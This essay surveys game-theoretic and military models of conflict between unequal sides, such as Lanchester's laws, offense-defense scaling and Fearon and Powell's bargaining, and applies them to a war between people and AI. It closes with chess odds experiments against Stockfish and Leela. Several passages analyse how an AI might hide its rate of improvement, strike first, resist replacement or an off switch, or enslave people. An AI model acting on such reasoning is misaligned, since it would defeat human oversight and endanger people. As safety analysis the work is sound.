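Lanchester's linear law applies when the fighting breaks up into duels, as when two groups with swords meet in a narrow pass and the extra soldiers have to wait their turn. Each side's strength is its number of soldiers multiplied by their individual effectiveness, so a force outnumbered ten to one needs ten times the effectiveness per soldier to fight to a draw.

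In his square law, every soldier can shoot at any enemy. If A attackers each disable defenders at rate α, and D defenders each disable attackers at rate δ, then

- D falls at a rate of αA
- A falls at a rate of δD

and it follows that αA² − δD² stays constant throughout the battle. The attackers win if αA² is larger than δD² at the start. Numbers count twice, because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to get through. A force outnumbered ten to one now needs 100 times the effectiveness.

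The laws also differ in how many losses the loser can inflict on the winner. If 1,000 attackers fight 100 defenders of equal quality until no defenders are left, the attackers lose 100 under the linear law but about 5 under the square law, because 1,000² − 100² is roughly 995². A badly outnumbered defender in an open, long-range battle is therefore poor at punishment as well as denial.

Tactics can reduce the larger side's advantage. If the 1,000 attackers arrive in ten separate groups of 100, the defenders need only 10 times the effectiveness to match them under the square law, rather than 100 times. Narrow ground, concealment and anything else that stops the larger side from using all its forces at once help the smaller side in the same way. An AI that coordinated its forces well would presumably avoid sending them in separate groups.

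Lanchester's equations are deterministic. Hirshleifer notes that they are the limit of the ratio formula as m goes to infinity, where the side with the greater effective strength always wins. That limit is the worst case for the weaker side, and real battles are less predictable. But the square law still shows roughly how much ingenuity it would take to offset a large disadvantage in numbers, and a more intelligent rival would probably have better weapons too.

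### What happens when both sides invest more

The ratio formula implies that if both sides double their efforts, nothing changes. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this is often wrong. (This is Ben Garfinkel, not the Michelle Garfinkel who wrote with Skaperdas.) A wall along half of a country's border is nearly useless because an attacker can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. They suggest that France's Maginot Line might have been an example, since cost was a significant reason it didn't cover the Belgian border.

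One invasion model has a front with several points where the attacker might break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. Only a limited number of troops can usefully fight at one point, and the attacker needs some multiple of the defender's local forces to break through.

In an example with 10 points, each side can place at most 1 unit of force at a point, and the required ratio is two to one. If each side has 1 unit in total, the defender spreads it evenly and has 0.1 at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 (twice the defending force there) and gets 0.8 through. If each side has 3 units, the attacker breaks through at three points and gets 1.2 units through in total. If each side has 5, the defender has 0.5 at every point, which is enough to stop a full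 unit of attackers, so nothing gets through. Increasing both sides' forces equally therefore helps the attacker at first and then the defender.

The software model works in a similar way. A program contains N flaws. The attacker and the defender each look for them, independently and at random, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker wants zero-days, which are flaws that the software's developers and users don't know about. If one unit of effort finds one flaw, the expected number of zero-days is

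min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

which is the number of flaws the attacker finds, multiplied by the share that the defender has missed. For a program with 100 flaws:

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days if the attacker makes the same effort | Zero-days if the attacker makes ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

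The last column matters most to an outmatched defender. It shows that even when the defender stays at a ten-to-one disadvantage, the attacker's gains rise and then fall to zero, because extra effort doesn't help the attacker once the defender has found every flaw.

### What happens when only the attacker invests more

The result that investment eventually favours defence assumes that both sides' investments grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe measure the balance between attack and defence either at a fixed ratio of investments or by the ratio the attacker needs for a given level of success, and they ask how each measure changes as the defender's investment rises.

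Their formulas also show what happens if only the attacker's effort grows. If the defender has found 10 of the 100 flaws, an attacker who raises its effort from 10 units to 100 goes from 9 zero-days to 90, and the number never falls. In the invasion case, a defender who stays at 3 units lets 1.2 units through against an attacker with 3 and 4 units through against an attacker with 10. The attacker keeps gaining until it has exploited every gap, and the later phase that favours defence never arrives.

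The exception is a defender who has already closed the gaps. In the invasion example, a defender with 5 units stops an attacker of any size, because only a limited number of troops can attack one point at once. In the software example, a program with no flaws left is safe from any amount of searching. In these models, an outmatched group therefore has to reach full coverage before its rival exploits the gaps, and then maintain it, but doesn't have to match its rival's growth.

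That is a more attainable goal than parity, but it relies on strong assumptions. The invasion model has only one round. A rival with a hundred times the troops could send a second wave at a point where the first had worn down the defence, and then a third. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that more rounds would usually leave the basic pattern unchanged, but they haven't explored this in depth, and the assumption seems least safe when one side has vastly more troops to send. In the software model, nobody introduces new flaws, but real programmers add them all the time, so defenders have to find them faster than they appear.

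In both models, the list of points is also fixed and known. This assumption is reasonable for two armies with similar technology, but much less so against a more intelligent rival that can invent new ways in.

In some kinds of attack, full coverage may not be possible at all. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce the pattern:

- Full coverage of a point lets the defender hold it.
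- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at even one point, and nothing if it fails everywhere.

They think missile defence probably fails the second condition. Defensive missiles sometimes miss, and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them without the missiles getting in each other's way. If each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target, and each missile that gets through has a chance Q of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is

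Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A and D are the numbers of missiles on each side. Let P = 0.5 and Q = 1. With 10 attacking missiles and 20 interceptors, 2.5 get through. With 100 and 200, 25 get through, so growth on both sides simply favours the attacker. Growth on the attacker's side alone is far worse. A hundred interceptors allow about 0.01 hits from 10 missiles, 12.5 from 50, and 50 from 100. A defence that looks almost perfect can fail badly once the attacker has a few times more to throw at it.

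Drone swarms might favour the defender, because drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that defensive swarms could saturate the air around a target. They are also unsure about the near-term effect of automated tools for finding software flaws. More searching could help attackers at first, but both sides' tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders. An outmatched group does best to defend things that have few points of entry and can be fully covered, and to keep anything vital out of reach of weapons that can overwhelm it by numbers alone.

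### Why a middling advantage for the attacker can be worst

Bressler and colleagues find that making attack easier leaves everyone worse off, but only up to a point. In their model, two identical states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The loser of a war disappears and gets nothing from then on.

When defence has a large advantage, a small army is enough to deter attack, so the states live in peace and spend most of their income on other things. As attack gets easier, each state needs a larger and more expensive army to deter the other. Eventually no army they can afford is large enough to deter attack, and war breaks out.

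If attack and defence are about equally effective at that point, the war is terrible. An extra unit of arms does the most to improve a state's chances when neither attack nor defence has an advantage, so both sides arm heavily. The fighting also tends to bog down. When attack gets easier still, who strikes first matters more than who has the larger army. States spend less on arms, and wars are shorter and less destructive. Total welfare therefore falls and then partly recovers as attack gets easier, with the lowest point in the middle. (The recovery in arms spending depends on the states caring enough about the present. Perfectly patient states would put everything into arms, because winning would pay off forever.)

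Bressler and colleagues compare this with Japan's warring states period, roughly 1467 to 1600. For over a century, no warlord could easily conquer and hold large territories, and the country stayed in civil war. Better military organisation and new technology then made conquest possible, and a long peace followed unification.

This finding concerns the combined welfare of two equal states, and its upper end should not reassure an outmatched group. Each of two identical states has an even chance of being the one that survives a quick war. A group facing a much stronger rival would almost certainly be the one that disappears, and its rival's gains would not make up for that loss. The result carries over to that group only at the other end, where defence has such a large advantage that peace requires few arms. Bressler and colleagues also rank that outcome as the best for everyone.

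Before a weaker group's defences are good enough to deter its rival, improving them may take it from a position where the rival could win quickly to one where war is still likely but would be longer and bloodier. Even good defences may not deter a rival, since governments have often overestimated how well an attack would go. Bressler and colleagues list Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592 and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 among the wars that attackers expected to win quickly but that turned into years of attrition.

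## Models of bargaining when one side keeps growing stronger

In the contest models, a rival either attacks or does not. A real rival can also threaten to attack and accept a concession instead. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that under very broad conditions both sides would prefer some settlement to fighting, because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. They could instead divide the prize roughly as they expect a war to divide it, and share what the war would have destroyed.

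Suppose that the prize is worth 1 in total and that the winner of a war takes all of it. One side, the riser, is gaining power, and the other, the decliner, is losing it. The riser's chance of winning today is p₁, which could come from a contest success function. War would cost the riser c_R and the decliner c_D, both as shares of the prize. On average, war is then worth

- p₁ − c_R to the riser
- 1 − p₁ − c_D to the decliner

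With p₁ = 0.3 and both costs at 0.2, the riser expects 0.1 and the decliner expects 0.5 from a war, which would waste the remaining 0.4. Any split that gives the riser more than 0.1 and less than 0.5 is better for both than fighting.

That makes war look avoidable, but the weaker side may still lose some of what it has. Under the attack rule, a defender who deterred an attack kept everything, whereas here the rival can use its chance of winning to demand a share. If that chance rises to 0.9, war is worth 0.7 to the riser, and a decliner who holds more than 0.3 of the prize has to hand over the excess or fight. A group could lose most of its holdings this way without any fighting.

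Some things, such as a group's survival, seem impossible to divide. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility isn't a separate cause of war. The two sides could draw lots, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction, but neither can trust the other to accept a loss instead of fighting.

Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational sides go to war. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. The other is a commitment problem, where a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

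### Why the declining side may attack first

Suppose the riser's chance of winning increases from p₁ to p₂ next round and stays there. A gain next round is worth δ times the same gain now. If the whole prize is worth 1, this round accounts for 1 − δ and all later rounds together for δ.

Once power has shifted, the riser can get p₂ − c_R by fighting, so it won't settle for less. That leaves the decliner with at most 1 − p₂ + c_R. The best peace the decliner can hope for is to have everything this round and that much afterwards:

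(1 − δ) + δ(1 − p₂ + c_R)

Fighting now is worth 1 − p₁ − c_D. The decliner prefers to fight if this is larger, which simplifies to

δp₂ − p₁ > c_D + δc_R

The left side is roughly the rising side's gain in power, and the right side is what a war would waste. When the condition holds, the declining side starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later.

With p₁ still at 0.3, both costs still at 0.2, and δ = 0.95, the right side is 0.39. If p₂ = 0.9, the left side is 0.555, so the decliner attacks. If p₂ = 0.6, the left side is 0.27, so there is peace.

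In the first case, both sides would prefer a certain deal to war. The decliner would get everything this round and 48% of the prize from then on. That is worth about 0.51 to the decliner, against 0.5 from war, and about 0.49 to the riser, against 0.1 from war. But once the riser's chance of winning is 0.9, it can get 0.7 by fighting, so it will go back on the deal and demand at least that much. As Powell explains, the side that is weak today has to "buy off its temporarily strong adversary", and it can only do so with promises that it will later want to break. The decliner knows this, so it fights before the riser grows stronger.

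*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) shows that large, rapid shifts in power lead to waste of this kind even when neither side has any secrets. A slower rise makes attacking less attractive because the decliner keeps possession for longer. Suppose that p rises from 0.3 to 0.9 in equal steps over n rounds. The riser can accept getting nothing in the meantime because it will get 0.7 at the end, and the condition for war at the start is the same as before with δⁿ in place of δ. At δ = 0.95, the decliner attacks only if the rise takes six rounds or fewer. At δ = 0.99, the rise has to take at least 34 rounds to avoid an attack. A group that cares a lot about its distant future therefore has reason to worry about even quite slow growth in a rival.

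There are few historical tests of the extreme case. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) describe large and rapid economic shifts between states as "exceedingly rare".

In a conflict with an AI that keeps improving, people would be the declining side. Under the condition, they have a reason to act early, while p₁ is low, and the AI has a reason to hide how fast it is improving or to strike first. Once people have fallen far behind, preventive war loses its appeal. For example, if p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.95, the left side is about 0.10, and people do better to wait because a war is already worth nothing to them.

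Humanity also consists of many players with different interests. A company that profits from each improvement, or a government that fears a foreign competitor, may keep strengthening an AI even when humanity as a whole would do better to stop. The AI might be a declining side too, if it expects its developers to replace it with a newer system with different goals.

The expense of deterrence can itself lead to war. Powell compares the cost of deterring an attack with the expected cost of trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose the decliner in the example could keep 0.7 of the prize for good, but only by spending 0.3 on defences in every round. That leaves it 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 it expects from war. If its defences have to keep pace with a growing rival, it will have to spend more over time, and war will become more attractive.

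### Why deterrence may only delay the loss

Suppose that the decliner doesn't attack and power shifts. The most it can then keep is 1 − p₂ + c_R:

| Riser's chance of winning (p₂) | Riser's cost of war (c_R) | Most the weaker side can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

These are upper limits, which the weaker side reaches only if the bargaining favours it. At p₂ = 0.9 and c_D = 0.2, its expected payoff from war is negative, so the rising side might be able to make it accept almost any terms.

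In the third row of the table, the weaker side can still keep a fifth of the prize even though the riser is nearly certain to win, because winning would cost the riser a fifth of the prize's value. As in the contest models, the weaker side's security then depends almost entirely on its rival's costs. But growth tends to reduce c_R as well as raise p₂, which is why 0.3 in the second row falls to 0.03 in the last.

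Delay is still worth something. Keeping everything for ten more rounds is worth 40% of the whole prize at δ = 0.95 and less than 10% at δ = 0.99. The weaker side might also use the time to find a way of hurting its rival that stays effective as the rival grows stronger.

### Three causes of war between people and AI

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AGIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. Most conflicts between human groups end without war, but Goldstein argues that much of what makes this possible could be missing between people and AIs. He concentrates on three causes of war: information failures, power shifts and missing focal points.

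An information failure occurs when the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning and each side's cost of war is 0.2, each expects 0.55 from war. Together they expect 1.1, so no division of a prize worth 1 can satisfy both. More generally, there is no deal if their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 1 + c_R + c_D.

Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds in a war between people and AIs would be hard to estimate. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. People and AIs have never fought a war, and one might be fought largely over computer networks, with weapons that affect machines very differently from people. Researchers also understand little about how AI systems reach decisions.

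All of this shows that both sides could be uncertain about who would win, but not that they would disagree. Goldstein anticipates this objection and gives reasons to expect disagreement too. People and AIs may analyse the same evidence in very different ways. Officials who think of AIs as docile tools may put their own chance of victory at 1. Bluffing also works better when the other side has little other evidence. A very intelligent AI might be able to estimate the odds accurately, but people would have no obvious reason to believe its estimate.

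Power shifts cause the commitment problem described above. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep improving as developers train them with more data and computing power. He also expects some abilities to appear suddenly, and thinks AIs may speed up their own improvement by doing AI research. The evidence for sudden jumps comes from test scores, but a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can make steady progress look abrupt. Even without sudden jumps, AIs that improve AIs could shift power quickly.

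Some bargains are especially hard to strike because they would themselves shift power. Fearon's example is the Golan Heights, high ground that gives whoever holds it a military advantage. Goldstein thinks an off switch would be similar. An AI that agreed to have one would be weaker in every later negotiation, and people who agreed to do without one would also be weaker. A right for AIs to improve themselves raises the same difficulty, because even a limited right would shift power somewhat.

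His third cause affects how far a war would go once it started. Both sides may prefer a limited war to a total one, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

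Schelling argued that people keep wars limited with the help of focal points, which are limits so conspicuous that each side expects the other to notice and respect them. Examples are a coastline and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits work best when they protect something on both sides. AIs may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in exchange for their own, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Limits matter a great deal to an outmatched group, because it might survive a limited war but not a total one.

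Goldstein's remedies follow from his three causes:

- Better tests, research into how AI systems work and war games could bring the two sides' estimates closer together.
- Limits on the growth of AI capabilities, including a ban on AIs improving AIs, could prevent a large power shift.
- A territory for AIs (he suggests Antarctica) and a clear distinction between civilian and military AIs could supply the missing focal points. So could a published list that matched each human city to a computing cluster.

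He would also like to see more trade between people and AIs, and some form of democratic government that includes AIs.

Limiting capabilities most directly addresses the condition for preventive war. In the earlier example, there is peace as long as p₂ stays below about 0.73. But somebody has to enforce the limit indefinitely, against the AI's interest in growing and the interest of every company that would profit from a better system. The territory could be counterproductive if AIs used it to build up their strength out of sight. Democracy is hard to apply to parties that can copy themselves, since whoever makes the most copies would win the vote.

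Goldstein restricts his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. He says strategic models of conflict would be no more useful for dramatically stronger AIs than for "humans who step on ant-hills", because the costs of conflict shrink as the power gap grows. The bargaining model can still be solved in that case, with p₂ = 1 and c_R = 0, and the weaker side keeps nothing.

### What an AI would lose by defeating people

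More optimistic writers argue that c_R would stay well above zero even for a very capable AI, because it would lose something valuable by destroying or impoverishing people. In the simplest version, from the research group AI Impacts, if everyone on Earth died, the AI would probably stop running too. It needs electricity from power stations that people operate and repair. Its chips last about 5–7 years, and replacing them requires an extremely complicated global supply chain that depends on engineers' know-how.

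An AI could learn to do all this itself, but it would have to practise before it could be confident of success. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making semiconductors much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could also try to persuade or enslave the people with the right skills, but there are a lot of them, in many countries.

This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would kill everyone while it still depended on them. It is a weaker reason to think that people would stay in control, because an AI could take power and keep the engineers working. One reader complains that the post overstates the AI's difficulties by overlooking obvious ways to reduce them. The AI also may not need to practise in secret. If robots become cheaper than workers, companies will put them in power stations and chip factories, and the AI will depend less on people even if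 it never planned this.

### Trade and legal rights for AIs

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think that trade could give AIs a more lasting reason to keep the peace. Their paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, starts from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. The owner may delete or retrain it at will, and courts and police would support the owner. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's therefore expects to lose everything whether or not it behaves, so threats of further punishment have little effect.

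In their model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. If both sides ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would have been better off ignoring each other.

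Salib and Goldstein propose small, ordinary contracts between humans and AIs, such as one in which an AI develops a vaccine in return for computing power. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. To make the small contracts worth having, the AI would also need the rights to own property and to sue people who harmed it, which corporations already have. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 gained from a successful attack.

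They leave discounting out of this calculation and suggest that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is wrong, because if future trades are discounted enough, no number of them will suffice. If each trade is worth δ times the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999 it is worth only 3,000. A party that makes a thousand trades a year can meet this requirement even if it values next year at only 60% of this one. The important comparison is therefore between the value of a year of trade and the gain from an attack.

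The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000, no matter how long it traded before attacking. A real attacker would keep its earlier profits, so a long history of profitable trade doesn't protect people unless the AI expects the profits to continue.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace isn't guaranteed even when trade is worth more, because each side should trade only if it is confident enough that the other won't attack. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each needs to think the other is at least 50% likely to be peaceful. If it is worth 14,000, 10% is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AIs the rights early, before they are dangerous, as a costly signal that people intend to cooperate.

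They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between human groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither study concerns a group that could do without the other's labour altogether.

Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to explain why an AI might keep hiring people after it had become better than them at every job. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of billable work. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI whose goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use all its computing power to search for primes.

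This works only if the AI is short of a resource that people don't use up. Salib and Goldstein expect an AI that is short of chips to hire people, since people don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, it does better to do the work itself and take the energy that keeps people alive. They add that a more capable AI might overcome an energy shortage, for instance by inventing fusion reactors. But chips take energy, materials and factory space to make, so an AI that wanted ever more chips could eventually want the land and power that people use. And if simple robots with cheap chips could look after the servers, the AI could save its best chips for primes without hiring anyone.

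Comparative advantage explains why the lawyer hires the accountant, but not why she doesn't take the accountant's house. Trade protects people only if the AI would lose more by ending it than it would gain by taking what they have. In the bargaining model, the AI's profits from future trade are part of c_R. As human work becomes less useful, those profits fall towards zero.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if human labour loses its value to AIs, or if AIs become so powerful that they would lose almost nothing in a war. In the worst case, they say, rights would delay a conflict that would otherwise come at once. The delay could even do harm if the AI used its earnings to become so strong that people had no chance of winning.

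To prevent that, they would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence. They also suggest ways to keep war damaging, such as an off switch that works only some of the time, or an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. Crippling chip production is a well-chosen punishment because it would hurt an AI far more than it would hurt most people. It would work as long as the AI needed new chips from factories that people could disable, even if the AI no longer needed any workers. The legal bans are less robust because they work only if people can catch and punish an AI that breaks them.

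### A superintelligence that holds back for its own gain

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, claims that even a superintelligence with no concern for people may have good reason not to take everything from them. He begins with a case in which people can punish theft, and the AI trades as long as people would lose less by punishing theft than they would from the theft itself. He then considers a case in which people can't punish theft.

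In his second model, several equally strong superintelligences each control an area, and people can move between them. An AI that takes too much loses its producers to a rival, so it may prefer to take a little at a time. In the third model, people have nowhere else to go, but the AI still has what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest, meaning that it controls so much of people's output that it gains when they produce more. It therefore taxes them as a sensible dictator would, leaving them enough to make work worthwhile.

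The same formula covers both models. Let S be what the AI gets in the first round by taking everything, s what it gets in each later round after doing so, and T what it gets in every round by taking only part. Restraint pays if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 10, the AI holds back if δ is at least 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be that patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

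The result requires T to be larger than s, meaning the AI gets more from people who still have a reason to work than from people it has robbed. Suppose it can instead seize the mines and farms, run them with machines, and make 40 a round. Then s is larger than T, and the condition would require δ to be at least 1.17, which is impossible. Patience now makes the outcome worse for people, because a patient AI gives more weight to later rounds, when it does better without them. Competition doesn't help either, since a rival has no reason to attract refugees whose work it doesn't need.

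Thompson's optimism is also more about human survival than human control. In his second and third models, people cannot stop the AI taking whatever it likes, and he says the same logic would apply if it enslaved them. A profit-seeking slave-owner would give them food and healthcare as long as that raised their output.

In his last model, a superintelligence gets only one chance to take from people. People can refuse to produce more than they need to live on, which leaves no surplus to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance, which it does if βE ≥ I. Here E is the value of the goods to the AI, β is the discount factor for having to wait for them, and I is what it could get elsewhere by ignoring people. With E = 50 and I = 40, it pays if β is at least 0.8.

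Thompson bases this clever bargaining strategy for a weak group on a model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The strategy works only while people can produce the goods better than the AI can. If automation raises I to 50, the AI never pays, and in Thompson's model it ignores people and leaves them at subsistence level. That assumes they have nothing else worth taking, but their land might be worth taking even if their small harvest is not. An AI strong enough to enslave people could also break the strike by threatening them.

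Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, which he says would have little reason to steal but might still do people great harm as a side effect, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. But an AI that had no use for their labour or goods wouldn't accept either as payment, and if it wanted their land it could take it. People could offer little more than a promise not to damage something it valued, and that promise would matter to the AI only if they were able to do the damage.

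## Experiments on contests between unequal opponents

The contest and bargaining models start from the attacker's chance of winning, which nobody knows for a war between people and a more intelligent rival. Board games let people measure something similar, which is how much extra material makes up for a difference in skill. In an odds game, the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. If the weaker player scores 50% against an opponent who starts without a knight, an extra knight makes up for the difference in skill between those two players.

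Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts half. A lead of 400 points means ten points for every one the opponent scores, and each further 400 multiplies that by ten. For scale, players at the three main international titles are typically rated around 2300 (FIDE Master), 2400 (International Master) and 2500 or more (grandmaster).

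### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how large a material advantage an ordinary player needs to beat Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess engines. He put his own rating at about 1100, roughly converted from his online ratings, and Stockfish's at 3549. With equal pieces, the rating formula gives him about one chance in 1.3 million. He then removed some of Stockfish's pieces. The usual scale counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so a full side is worth 39.

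| Missing from Stockfish's side | His extra material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 8% | Lost every game he tried |
| Rook | 15% | About 20 losses before a draw, then some 30 more games before a win |
| Two bishops | 18% | Two wins and two losses |
| Queen | 30% | Lost one game in ten |

At queen odds, he tried to avoid big mistakes and trade pieces whenever he could. He began with 39 points against 30, which is 30% more. If each side loses all its knights and bishops, he has 27 against 18, which is 50% more. Equal losses increase the larger side's proportional advantage, and having fewer pieces on the board also gives Stockfish fewer ways to set traps.

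The extra rook was worth much less to him than its nominal 5 points. A rook starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game, so he was in effect playing the opening against Stockfish with equal forces. By the time he could use the extra rook, he had usually lost most of his lead. A weaker side's reserves help only if it can use them before it has lost.

A player also needs some skill to use extra material. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimated that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. A child who starts a queen ahead will often lose their own queen during the game. This is why titotal's father could beat him without a queen when he was a boy, while Stockfish can't now.

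titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who had compared people fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and said that the amateur can't expect to win. titotal's answer is that the amateur can win if he has an extra queen, and that people who caught a hostile AI early might have far more than that: every army in the world, against a system that still needed human power stations. He doesn't claim to know what the equivalent of a queen would be in a real war. He accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side.

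The experiment shows that a large enough advantage in resources can beat a huge advantage in skill. But the amounts in the table are unreliable, partly because four games at two-bishop odds are too few to measure anything well. The other reason is that Stockfish chooses the moves that work best against perfect replies. When it's a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so it doesn't favour the ones an amateur would answer badly.

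Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain how Stockfish differs from a human expert giving odds. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time can't be exploited, but can't exploit anyone either. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the random player still wins and loses equally often, while a player who always chooses paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. Stockfish plays chess more like the random player, and a human expert giving odds plays more like the one who always chooses paper.

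### Engines trained to exploit human mistakes

Since then, volunteers have adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play odds games against people on the website Lichess. Their first version used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself, but this wasn't enough at large handicaps. The network had learned from games that started with all the pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) describes how the network's play got worse as more pieces were missing, especially bishops, which it "seemed to hallucinate" back onto the board.

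The volunteers then trained networks specifically for odds games. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and another developer in the same discussion say that a Leela network plays without some of its pieces against a second network that imitates human players, and the two never swap sides. The new network trains on 100,000 to 500,000 of these games and learns both how to play the weaker position and what mistakes a human is likely to make in the stronger one.

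The search also had to change. Leela chooses moves by examining possible continuations, and examining more of them improved its odds chess only up to a point. Beyond that, the search found the correct reply to each trap, so Leela stopped setting traps that a human would have fallen into. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a method that stops the engine's model of its opponent from improving as the search goes deeper. In a test at queen odds with 800 positions examined per move, the method raised Leela's win rate from 35% to 58%. Against people online, it raised Leela's rating by about 150 points.

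Leela's results are far better than Stockfish's. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match in which the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman had an extra knight and 15 minutes per game, plus 10 seconds per move. Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2, a score of 83%. The best earlier result at this handicap and speed was 33%, which another engine, Komodo Dragon, scored over three matches against grandmasters.

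In fast games, even the world's best chess players usually lose to the engine Leela when they start with an extra knight. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) records 16 such games between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move. Nakamura won the first, drew two and lost 13. Before that, players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, with no wins. Nakamura later lost a 14-game match with an extra rook by 9.5 to 4.5, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

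### How strong a human has to be to break even

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes the event that provides the best evidence on slow games. On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players at a Jerusalem chess club played Leela, each with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Wins and draws earned prize money, and having the players together in one place made cheating difficult. Leela ran on two home computers, played up to a dozen games at once, and moved at the speed of a fast game throughout.

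Leela played 31 of the 38 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. The humans' average rating was 2166, so by the Elo formula Leela performed at a rating of 2321. Against titled players its performance was higher, at 2417. Everyone who beat it at rook odds scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of accuracy, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's. Some players scored over 90% and still lost.

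The Leela Chess Zero project used these and other games to estimate the rating a human needs to score 50%. The blitz column is for games of about 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move.

| Missing from Leela's side | Slow games | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | About 2600 | Well above the world's top 50 |
| Rook | About 2400 | About 2900 |
| Queen | Not played in Jerusalem | Close to 2400 |

The knight entry for blitz follows from the 4% score of the top 50 players. The figures for slow games are rough. The rook odds figure relies heavily on 17 games against titled players, and an estimate from so few games could easily be wrong by 150 points in either direction. Jerusalem provided even less evidence for the knight odds figure, because Leela played only two such games there, winning both. Many of the players were also teenagers who were probably better than their ratings. The people making the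 estimates also develop the bots, though anyone can look up the games.

In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore its engine, Leela, over 30 consecutive fast games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at 3 minutes per game, and that nobody came close to the prize. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move, and Grandmasters and International Masters played more than 400 further games. One of them, Jeffery Xiong, lost more games than he won on his first day but won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14. The runner-up, International Master Felix Xie, scored 25 to 32, and nobody else got near an even score.

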